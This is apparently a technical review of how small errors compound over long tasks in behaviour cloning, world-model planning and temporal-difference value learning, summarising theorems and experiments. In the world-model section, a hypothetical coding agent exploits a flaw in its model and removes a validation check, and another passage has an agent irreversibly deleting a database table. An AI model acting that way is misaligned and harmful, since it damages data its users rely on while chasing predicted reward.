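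A method that compares whole sequences can avoid the factor of H in principle, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical at realistic scales. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth with H for a simplified class of language models. With more computation, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K, for any fixed number K, when there are only two possible tokens.

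Imperfect training can similarly make the guarantee depend on the horizon H. When training stops short of the optimum, the log-loss guarantee remains independent of H only if one measures the shortfall as total excess loss over a whole run. If a network's excess loss per token stays the same as runs get longer, the total grows in proportion to H, and so does the bound on the share of reward lost.

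### When actions are continuous

Simchowitz and colleagues have the strongest result against the optimistic view. They study control problems, in which states and actions are real numbers such as positions and motor commands, and the learner has only recordings of the expert. The problems look easy because the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the state, and because disturbances die out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

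The learner in their main theorem uses a "simple" policy, which is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state. For any such learner there is a system in which, up to a constant,

cost on the learner's own runs ≥ the smaller of 1.05ᴴ × ε and a fixed threshold

where ε is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's runs. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It applies to cloning, to reinforcement learning on recorded data and to every other method that never interacts with the system, because it depends only on the form of the finished policy.

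For an intuition, imagine learning to steer a boat from recordings in which the boat never leaves its course. Nothing in them reveals whether the boat has a wheel or a tiller, and pushing a tiller to the left turns a boat to the right. Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional version:

x(t+1) = ξρ·x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the distance from the intended course, u is the action, ρ is a known number greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. Near x = 0, any smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on ξ. These factors are 2ρ apart, so at least one has a size of ρ or more. This is the recursion e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε with L above 1. If ρ = 1.1, then for one of the two signs a small initial error grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

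This boat is unstable when left alone. The main theorem uses a more intricate system that is stable when left alone but that the imitator makes unstable. The construction has two such systems that look identical in the recordings. To match the recordings, the learner has to act in a certain way along one direction, and any smooth policy that does so will amplify errors in another direction in one of the two systems. A learner that did nothing would be safe, but it would not be imitating the expert. In simulations of such a system, random actions ended up doing better than every learned policy. The cloned policy's performance on its own runs got worse during training while its error on held-out recordings improved, so a developer watching only the usual validation score would have missed the decline.

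If the system is unstable without control, the factor is 2ᴴ, so a one-in-a-million error can reach the maximum cost in about 20 steps. In the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth, even if its policy is random, abrupt or based on the full history of the run. The proof requires a system with enough dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of H.

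Language models avoid this because their actions are discrete. A model that writes the same token as the expert has matched it exactly, which leaves no small deviation for later steps to magnify. A learned steering angle, however, almost never matches the expert's exactly. From N exact samples of a smooth curve, a learner can estimate the rest of the curve to within about 1/N and still be slightly off almost everywhere. The chance q of at least one disagreement is then 1, so the whole-run argument guarantees only that the loss is no more than the maximum possible, which is true of any learner. Rounding the angles to a fixed grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound exponentially.

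Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet policies trained to imitate an expert on it showed no compounding up to 500 steps. This is compatible with the exponential bound, which describes the worst system that meets the assumptions, and Walker2d evidently isn't such a system.

There are also ways round the bound for stable systems, some of which the boat example illustrates. A policy can alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx, one of which cancels the deviation completely within two steps, whatever the sign of ξ. A policy with memory can try an action, see which way the boat turns and work out ξ. Knowing the dynamics in advance also helps, as it did for the H² barrier. Simchowitz and colleagues show that even plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states, for instance because someone added noise to the controls.

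### Executing several actions at a time

Robotics researchers already had a remedy that worked in practice, called action chunking. The policy observes once, predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give theoretical support for this explanation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They prove that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy's behaviour stable if the system is stable when left alone. During a chunk, the imperfect policy can't react to its own deviation, and the system has time to damp it. Chunking also removed the exponential error growth in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. It works poorly for an unstable system such as a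 broom balanced on a palm, where acting without feedback for even a moment lets the error grow.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested whether this is why chunking helps. They suspected that it helps instead because human demonstrators act on information the robot doesn't have. A person might pause before inserting a part. Most robot policies see only the last frame or two, so they can't tell how long a pause has lasted. Each time such a policy observes again, it may keep waiting, possibly forever. A chunk that covers the whole pause gets the robot past it. Demonstrators like this are non-Markovian, meaning their actions depend on the past as well as the present state.

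The researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks, using demonstrations either from people or from automated experts that chose actions based only on what the policy could also see. With human demonstrations, success peaked when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions per observation. With the automated experts, success was highest when the robot observed after every action. The researchers then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert in one task, where a robot attaches a leg to a table, and success again peaked at an intermediate number of actions per observation.

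The researchers used the same task to test compounding directly with HG-DAgger, which trains the policy on corrections. If chunks help mainly by limiting compounding, this training should help most when the robot observes after every action, and long chunks should lose their advantage. In each of three rounds, an annotator marked where each failed run went wrong, the automated expert took over from there, and the policy trained on 40 of the resulting corrections. The researchers repeated this separately for five chunk lengths. The best chunk length did not noticeably change for the non-Markovian expert, while results for the Markovian expert tilted slightly towards shorter chunks. The corrections fixed slips such as missed insertions, but the robot still got stuck repeatedly realigning the leg.

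This is evidence against compounding as the main reason, but the test has weaknesses. The corrections came from the same kind of expert, so those from the non-Markovian expert included its hidden pauses and may have reinforced the confusion, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The policies trained on the Markovian expert already did best without chunks, which left little room for improvement.

Varying the amount of data gave a clearer sign of compounding. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the Markovian expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200 or more, that advantage disappeared. In this task, compounding seems to matter mostly when data are scarce.

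On a different task, hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that chunks still helped with a Markovian expert that the policy could fully observe. Zeng's team offers two hypotheses to explain this result. The experiment may have used too little data, or the expert's success rate of about 70 percent may be to blame, since discarding its failed runs could make the remaining ones non-Markovian.

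Giving the robot a longer memory worked better than chunking. With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian program, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs. The best policy that saw two frames executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6 percent. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate rose from 75 to 90 percent when the policy saw eight frames instead of two, although with 20 trials per setting the difference could be chance. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also reports that policies without explicit chunks matched the performance of chunking in simulation and on real robots.

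### What divides the two camps

A robot with two frames of memory cannot represent a non-Markovian expert's policy. Some of the trouble that roboticists blamed on compounding may therefore be misspecification, and a longer memory helps because it lets the robot represent that policy.

When controls are continuous, whether small errors grow depends a lot on the machine's stability. If the machine settles down when left alone, developers can keep them from growing by using action chunks, memory or noisier demonstrations. If it doesn't, ordinary demonstrations may not be enough, and the learner may need expert corrections, practice on the machine, a good model of its dynamics or demonstrations that cover many more states.

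The codebase agent chooses discrete tokens, so the exponential bounds don't apply to it. Instability also matters less for its guarantee, because in the whole-run argument the first disagreement already counts as a total loss. The main uncertainty is whether the agent can represent the engineer's policy at all. Some of the engineer's decisions depend on meetings and past incidents that aren't reflected anywhere in the repository, and a cloned agent can't reproduce those decisions however many recordings it trains on.

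Training on more recordings should help distinguish the two cases. If the expert is realizable, the gap between agent and engineer should keep shrinking at every task length. If not, the theory allows the gap to level off above zero, and at a higher value for longer tasks.

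## The case that world-model errors are the main danger

An agent with no expert to copy has to work out which actions lead to good results, and trying them all for real may be slow, expensive or dangerous. A world model lets the agent try them in simulation first. An agent that only copies an expert doesn't need to predict what its actions will do.

Agents use world models in two main ways. A planning agent predicts the results of many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Other agents train inside the model, where a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy using simulated runs as if they were real.

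Both methods rely on rollouts, in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, then uses that prediction as its next input. Each step adds a new error, and the error already in the input distorts the output further. The model was also trained on real states, so its own slightly wrong predictions are unfamiliar inputs. This is the same covariate shift that affects the imitator, but it happens before the agent has acted.

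### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, which limits how far off a policy's estimated value can be when the model is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024) found the tightest possible version of this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

It measures one-step error by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any event. If the tests really pass 90 percent of the time after an edit and the model predicts 89.9 percent, the total variation is 0.001. When the total variation is δ, the two distributions have 1 − δ of their probability in common. Suppose the model's largest one-step error is δ, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the same policy runs from the same start in both the model and the real environment.

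1. After one step, the predicted and real distributions over states still share at least 1 − δ of their probability.
2. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of what they still shared, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ.
3. The part they don't share is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is no more than tδ. In the worst case this part earns a full point in one world and nothing in the other, so the predicted reward at that step is off by at most tδ.
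4. Adding up the steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives

error in predicted total reward ≤ δ × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = δH(H − 1)/2

With δ = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound allows the model's estimate of the total to be off by 4.95 points out of 100. The bound is quadratic in H for the same reason as the bound for cloning. Step 3 rounds up, and without the rounding the worst case is H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ.

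| H | Quadratic bound | Exact worst case | Worst case as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 4,499 | 2,050 | 68% |

At 3,000 steps, the quadratic bound is useless because it exceeds the total reward available. The exact worst case is smaller but still very bad, and Lobel and Parr show that a model can be this wrong. In their example, the real environment gives one point per step forever, but the model predicts a probability δ at each step of dropping into a state that gives nothing. This is the same cliff path as in the imitation bound, except that the cliff exists only in the model.

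Using the model to choose a plan can at most double the error. The model may overestimate the chosen plan's value by 4.95 points and underestimate the best plan's by 4.95, so the agent can lose up to 9.9 points. Errors in predicting the reward itself matter much less. If each predicted reward is off by at most 0.001, the total over 100 steps is off by at most 0.1, because the model doesn't use predicted rewards as inputs to later predictions.

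The size of the error also depends on how the task is scored. When the whole task earns a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error by Hδ, plus any error in judging the final state. Hδ is linear in H, but for 100 steps it is 10 percent of the reward, about twice the share in the table. The share is larger because a single final reward depends entirely on the last state, where the drift is largest, while per-step rewards also count the early steps, where the drift is smaller.

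### When the bound is exponential

Asadi and colleagues proved a bound that is the damping recursion from the start of this report, with the factor written as K. The bound grows exponentially when K exceeds 1. It doesn't contradict the simulation lemma, because it measures a different error.

Suppose an action moves a robot exactly 1 cm to the left or right at random, and the model predicts moves of 1.01 cm. None of the predicted positions matches a real one, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. Asadi and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 0.01 cm. After 100 steps, their bound on the error is 1 cm if K = 1 but almost 14 metres if K = 1.1.

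The quadratic bound therefore suits discrete states, such as whether a test passes or a function exists, where a prediction is either right or wrong. The bound already allows for one wrong prediction ruining every later step, so the total error cannot grow exponentially. For positions, speeds and temperatures, nearly every prediction is slightly wrong, and what matters is whether these small errors grow.

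K in this bound is the smaller of two constants, the model's and the environment's. A developer can tighten the bound by forcing the model to be smooth, but a model that is too smooth can't fit an environment that magnifies small differences, so its one-step error rises. Asadi and colleagues tested this trade-off by capping the weights of a neural network that modelled two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Policies trained in the model did best with an intermediate cap. Discounting also helps, because the error in the predicted value stays finite as long as γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, that allows a K of up to about 1.01.

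Interactions between errors can raise the growth factor. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of networks, such as a set of agents and tools and the links between them. If the links can change, the model has to predict them too, and errors about links cause errors about the things they connect, and vice versa. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step on its own, but a fifth of each also passes into the other. The paper's formula then gives a joint factor of 1.1, so both errors grow, even though each would die out alone. A codebase is also a network of this kind, because its modules depend on each other and those dependencies change with every refactor.

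Their experiments also show that such factors can track real errors only loosely. Of seven network shapes with 50 nodes, the fully connected network had by far the largest estimated amplification factor, 225, but none of its three runs diverged and its error after 32 steps was the lowest. A network with a few heavily connected hubs had an estimated factor of only 24, but all three of its runs diverged.

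### Why average accuracy misleads

Both bounds require the one-step error to be small on the states the policy visits. Developers usually measure this error on held-out data from the data-collection policy, but a planner may visit entirely different states.

Suppose the codebase agent's world model is right about 999 kinds of edit out of 1,000. The exception is removing a slow validation check, which the model predicts will speed up the software with no side effects, but which actually lets bad records into the database. An agent that chose edits at random would rarely come across this flaw, but one that searches for the edit with the highest predicted reward will find it and remove the check. Researchers call this model exploitation. A better search can therefore make the results worse, because a planner that considers more options has more chances to find one that the model overrates.

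The usual defence is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so the developer can penalise plans on which they disagree, or stop a rollout when the disagreement gets too large. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If none of the training data showed what happens without the validation check, for example, every model may confidently predict that nothing will happen.

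### MBPO and the case for short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, offered the standard answer for several years. Earlier methods often simulated whole tasks from the beginning, so a 1,000-step task required 1,000 steps of prediction. Their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), separates the length of the rollout from the length of the task:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it reaches.
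2. An ensemble of models trains on this experience.
3. The algorithm picks stored states at random and runs the current policy for k steps in the model from each one.
4. The policy trains mostly on these short simulated runs, and the cycle repeats.

Model errors can then accumulate over only k steps. The drawback is that the rollouts start in states that an older policy reached, which may not be where the current policy would go. Janner and colleagues bound the combined effect. Write d for the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities (in total variation), m for the model's one-step error on the new policy's states and r for the largest reward per step. After some simplification, the bound is

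predicted reward − real reward ≤ 2r × [γᵏd/(1 − γ)² + km/(1 − γ)]

As rollouts get longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps tightens the bound only if γᵏd is larger than m. With γ = 0.99, the bound is tightest at 11 steps if the model's error m is nine-tenths of the policy change d, and at 69 steps if it is half.

It is hard to know m before running the new policy. Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst, that the error on the old policy's states rises by 2d. Under that assumption m is always larger than d, so the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured the error as the policy moved away from the data and found that it rose, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on this measurement as well as the theorem.

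Their experiments used simulated robots on tasks of 1,000 steps. With a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

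They also tested for exploitation by comparing the rewards the Hopper policy earned in the model and in reality. The two were closely correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward, whereas an exploited model would have predicted much more reward than the policy earned. This is good evidence that short rollouts allow little exploitation, at least on smooth locomotion tasks where the agent keeps collecting fresh data.

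### Evidence against a fixed limit

A fixed k sets the same rollout length for every state, although a model may be reliable for hundreds of steps in one region and only two in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapted MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adjust its rollouts accordingly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on rollout length.

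NEUBAY is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It trains an ensemble of 100 world models. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, uses a single model throughout and stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. The models also use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so over H steps it can move at most H times as far. The limit rules out exponential growth, though the predictions can still be wrong. In one locomotion test without layer normalisation, the predicted states began to blow up after about 10 steps.

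In 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000. As the researchers tightened the stopping rule, the rollouts got shorter and the average score on 12 standard locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, then to 45.1, and to 22.5 under the strictest rule.

Short rollouts failed here because of the value estimate. When a rollout stops, the algorithm adds this estimate, its current forecast of the reward still to come, weighted by γᴴ, where H is now the length of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.99 after one step, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. In offline learning, these forecasts tend to be far too high for actions that the recordings don't cover, and the agent can't correct them by trying those actions. Shortening a rollout therefore trades world-model error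 for value-estimate error, which was worse in this setting.

The results don't show that long rollouts are better in general. Most competing methods keep rollouts short or penalise unfamiliar actions, and the best of them averaged 83.6 on the same locomotion datasets. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did badly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based rival. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty for uncertain predictions raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8, which suggests that the policy had been exploiting errors in the models. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset using the real environment, which is common practice but wouldn't be possible for a truly offline agent.

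The model's design also affects how errors grow. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) had four kinds of model predict 90 steps of a simulation after seeing the 10 real steps before them. The table shows some of the mean squared errors.

| Model | Circular motion | Rotating object | Pong (Atari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoSim (learns equations of motion) | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion Forcing (refines noisy guesses) | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 333 |
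| Transformer | 0.978 | 0.023 | 546 |
| Recurrent model from DreamerV3 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,095 |

As the researchers lengthened the rollouts, MoSim's error grew exponentially while the errors of the other three models changed much less. Li and colleagues point out that MoSim predicts each state from the previous one alone, which leaves little opportunity to correct earlier errors. They suggest that the other models' predictions gradually come to depend less on the particular run and more on how the environment generally behaves.

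Even so, MoSim was the most accurate model on both physics tasks in the table. For a planner that looks 90 steps ahead, the error at 90 steps matters more than the growth rate, although the growth rate will matter more if the rollout is long enough.

Training can also prepare a model for its own mistakes. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their world model is latent: it predicts a compact numerical summary of the scene instead of the images. During training, they fed its predictions back in as inputs and corrected the results against the recordings. This applies DAgger's remedy to a world model, and it takes little extra work because the recordings already contain the right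 answers.

Tang and colleagues tested the models by predicting 100 steps of held-out runs from LIBERO Long, a set of long household tasks in simulation. In all three examples they show, a model trained only on single-step predictions had produced badly corrupted scenes by step 100, while the new model's scenes remained recognisable. Policies trained in the single-step model succeeded in 61.4 percent of attempts and those trained in the new model in 71.2 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for the original robot policy. They also compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and the longest worked best. They attribute this to the policy earning a reward only for finishing the task, which short rollouts seldom reached. Fifty steps is well short of a full task, and they leave full-length rollouts to future work.

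### What replanning can and cannot reset

The usual reply to worries about long rollouts is that an agent can take the first few actions of its plan, observe the real result and plan again from there, which control engineers call model predictive control. The robots in the LIBERO experiments did something similar, looking at the scene again after every five actions. Each plan starts from the real state, so no prediction error carries over from the previous plan. By the simulation lemma with δ = 0.001, an agent that looks only 10 steps ahead misjudges the reward over those steps by at most 0.045 points, even in the middle of a month-long task.

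This is a strong reply for the codebase agent, because it can run the tests and observe the result within minutes. But that observation corrects the agent's view of the current state, not its world model. Unless the agent also learns from the surprise, it will make the same wrong prediction the next time the situation comes up. If each mistake is recoverable, the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon and does not compound.

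Replanning doesn't help when an action is irreversible, because the agent observes the harm too late to undo it. If an agent wrongly predicts that a database table is unused and deletes the only copy, a single error in predicting one step ahead is enough to lose the data. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is irreversible and the model misses the harm in 1 percent of those cases. Over 3,000 steps, the agent has about a 3 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, however often it replans. The risk is higher if the planner tends to choose actions whose harm the model misses.

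Hidden state causes a slower kind of failure. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that an agent that can't see the full state needs a belief about that state and a way to update it. The standard method is to predict the new state with the world model and then adjust the prediction to fit the latest observation. If the observation carries no information about the hidden part, the prediction for that part stays unchanged. The agent's belief about that part is then a rollout, with the model's outputs fed back in as inputs, even though the agent observes something at every step.

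For example, suppose the codebase agent converts a million customer records to a new format, and its world model predicts that nothing will be lost. The conversion actually cuts off long addresses, but no test checks for this. Every later test run passes, and the agent builds invoicing and delivery features on the damaged records. Observing the test results more often wouldn't reveal the error. The agent would have to check the addresses themselves while the original records still exist, ideally by converting a copy of the database first and comparing it with the original.

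## The case that value errors are the main danger

An agent that replans every ten steps still has to estimate the value of the state it expects to reach at step ten, and that estimate has to account for everything the plan leaves out. In the NEUBAY results, shorter rollouts made the agent perform worse because they made it rely more on its value estimates.

The argument that value errors are the main danger rests on three claims: the standard way of learning values lets errors build up as tasks get longer, the usual training metric hides these errors, and more data doesn't remove them.

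### How errors pass back along the chain

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The obvious way to learn it is to finish the task and add up the rewards. But this takes a complete run, and the total from an old run reflects the old policy's choices. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates after a single step, moving the current estimate towards a target built from the next one:

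target = reward + γ × Q(next state, the policy's next action)

Suppose the agent expected 50 points, earned 1 and now expects 46 more. With γ = 1, training lowers the earlier estimate towards 47. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping, and it lets an agent learn from steps recorded from any source, including worse policies. But if the later estimate is wrong, training copies the error into the earlier one.

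Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, work out how these errors add up for a fixed policy in a deterministic environment without discounting. Let Qₜ be the estimate at step t. Its residual is the mismatch with the one-step target:

dₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values have no mismatch, since each equals the next reward plus the next true value. Write Eₜ for the estimate minus the true value. Subtracting the true values from both sides gives dₜ = Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁, or Eₜ = dₜ + Eₜ₊₁. Now substitute for Eₜ₊₁, then for Eₜ₊₂, and so on to the end of the task, where no reward remains to forecast and the error is zero. All the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

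E₁ = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H

At any point in training, the value error at the start of a task exactly equals the sum of all the residuals that follow. Over a 1,000-step task, a constant residual of 0.01 adds up to an error of 10. If the residuals are instead independent, centred on zero and typically 0.01 in size, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3.

| H | Same sign | Independent | Same sign, γ = 0.99 |
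|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The training loss in TD learning is the average squared residual, which is 0.0001 in every cell of the table. A small training loss therefore does not guarantee a small value error, and a developer who sees only the loss can't tell a value error of 0.3 from one of 10.

Discounting puts a ceiling on the error, as the last column shows, but it does so by making the agent short-sighted.

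Without discounting, the value error grows at most linearly with H as long as the residuals stay the same size, which by itself isn't compounding. But there are reasons to expect most residuals to have the same sign. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every residual is positive because the network shrinks its estimates towards zero on a task where every reward is negative.

Choosing the best action has a similar effect. In Q-learning, the most common form of TD learning, the target uses the highest-valued next action. Suppose the codebase agent compares ten patches, each worth 50 points, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest forecast will average about 51.5, even though each forecast is unbiased, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier steps.

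At worst, errors in the value estimates cause larger errors. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, tracked the average estimate on a task where every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can exceed 0. In 14 of 15 runs of ordinary one-step TD learning, the average still rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900. The residuals themselves grew because inflated estimates produced inflated targets.

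### From a wrong forecast to lost reward

A wrong value estimate does no harm until the agent acts on it. The classical bound covers a greedy agent, which always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It assumes that the agent's estimate of every state's value is within ε of the best achievable value.

1. When comparing two actions, the agent adds each action's immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the state it leads to. Each total can therefore be off by at most γε.
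2. Choosing between the totals can double the error, as with plans chosen using a world model, so a single choice loses at most 2γε if the agent acts perfectly afterwards.
3. The agent may make another such mistake at every later step. With discounting, the total loss is at most 2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γε/(1 − γ).

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for a broader class of agents, including ones that avoid risk.

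The bound takes ε as given, but the error in the estimates may itself depend on the horizon. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start instead from the error in each round of training, when the algorithm recomputes its estimates from one another. If each round adds an error of at most δ, the loss can reach

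2γδ/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from learning, because bootstrapping can turn an error of δ per round into a value error of δ/(1 − γ). The other comes from acting on that value error at every step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the value estimates can be off by 0.1 points and the agent can lose 19.8 of a possible 100 points. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, the loss grows with the square of the horizon, as in the bounds for cloning and world models.

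Scherrer and Lesner argue that this guarantee is tight for a policy that applies one rule throughout. They also show that changing the rule from step to step can lower the bound to as little as 2γδ/(1 − γ), or about 0.2 points in the example.

Both bounds are for the worst case. If the agent overrates every state by 5 points, it still picks the right actions, because only errors that change the order of the actions matter. But long tasks can make that order hard to learn. In a simple test problem called the combination lock, there are H states in a row with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, the wrong one leads back to the start, and the agent loses a point at every step. With H = 4,096, the correct action in the first state is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097. The agent has to detect this one-point difference in the state where its estimate accumulates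 the most residuals.

### A thousand times more data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether offline reinforcement learning could solve long tasks with enough data. They chose four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle in which a robot arm must switch off lights, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Recordings lasted 1,000 steps for the cubes and puzzles and 4,000 for the maze. The largest datasets contained a billion steps, a thousand times the usual number.

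They also removed other sources of difficulty. The agents received exact positions rather than camera images, and scripted robots performing random tasks covered a wide range of the possible states. The same methods did well on versions with two cubes or a smaller puzzle.

On the full tasks, extra data often made no difference. One standard method, SAC+BC, learns one-step values and picks highly valued actions that stay close to the recorded ones. It solved the smaller of the two puzzles in 17 percent of attempts with a million steps of data and 16 percent with a billion. Larger networks, up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the cubes, and changes to eight other design choices did no better overall.

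The combination lock provided a cleaner test. One learner used one-step targets, and another used 64-step targets, which add up 64 real rewards before relying on an estimate. Both learners represented the same values with the same network, but the second needed only 1/64 as many links in its chain of estimates. For locks of up to 4,096 states, the two had similar training losses, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors, and its success fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, as expected from the telescoping sum.

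Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon on the robot tasks, using 25-step targets for the puzzles and 50-step targets for the others. They also tried splitting the policy into a high-level policy that chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a low-level policy that chooses the actions to reach it. The table gives success rates in percent with 100 million steps of data.

| Task | One-step values | n-step values | Split policy, imitation only | Split policy with values (double SHARSA) |
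|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 6 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 4 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 68 |

The first two columns differ mainly in the length of the target, so the results for the maze and the smaller puzzle are good evidence that one-step value learning was limiting the agent. With a billion steps, the n-step method stayed at 71 percent on the smaller puzzle and rose to 36 percent on the larger one.

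Value errors were the main obstacle on some of these tasks, but evidently not on the cubes. Longer targets made no difference there, while a split policy that only imitated the recordings, with no value estimates, succeeded in 26 percent of attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that long horizons can also make the policy hard to learn, even from perfect values, because the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way.

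### What each remedy gives up

An n-step target cuts the chain from H links to H/n, but its n rewards come from recorded actions. Suppose an engineer makes an excellent change and then wastes two days on something else. With a long target, the wasted days lower the estimated value of the change, even though the agent would not have wasted them.

Xu and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this trade-off. Let L be the training loss and A the average amount by which a recorded action is worse than the policy's own. Then

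(value error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second term grows. The errors in the second term don't average out because every bad action pushes the estimate down. With H = 1,000 and L = 0.0001, one-step targets give a typical error of 0.32. Ten-step targets reduce it to 0.13 if each recorded action loses 0.0001 points on average, but raise it to 0.91 if each loses 0.001.

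In tests on combination locks with clean recordings, the one-step learner's error rose about a thousandfold as the locks grew from 512 to 4,096 states, while the learner trained on 64-step targets avoided this build-up. But the 64-step learner failed as soon as the recordings contained any wrong actions, even when 88 percent of the 64-step segments had none.

The thousandfold rise is more than the theory predicts. A chain eight times as long should multiply the error by about 3 if the residuals are independent and by 8 if they share a sign. The residuals must also have grown, perhaps because a fixed one million updates was too few for the longest locks.

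The paper's own method, HQL, extends the target at each recorded action only if the agent's value estimate for that action is at least as high as for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Across six groups of robot tasks, HQL succeeded in 74 percent of attempts, compared with 49 percent for the best fixed-length target. Yet 77 percent of its targets were only one step long, and none exceeded six. Shortening the chain that little should reduce the error only slightly, so much of the gain probably has another cause. HQL also selects which recorded actions to rely on using the same value estimates it is supposed to correct.

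Another option is to combine value learning with action chunking, so that each value covers a whole chunk. This shortens the chain without attributing the results of later actions to the first one, but the agent can't react mid-chunk and has to search a much larger set of choices. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this method with eight-action chunks succeeded in every attempt at a two-cube task but in no attempt at either of two humanoid mazes. Each humanoid action consists of 21 numbers, so a chunk has 168.

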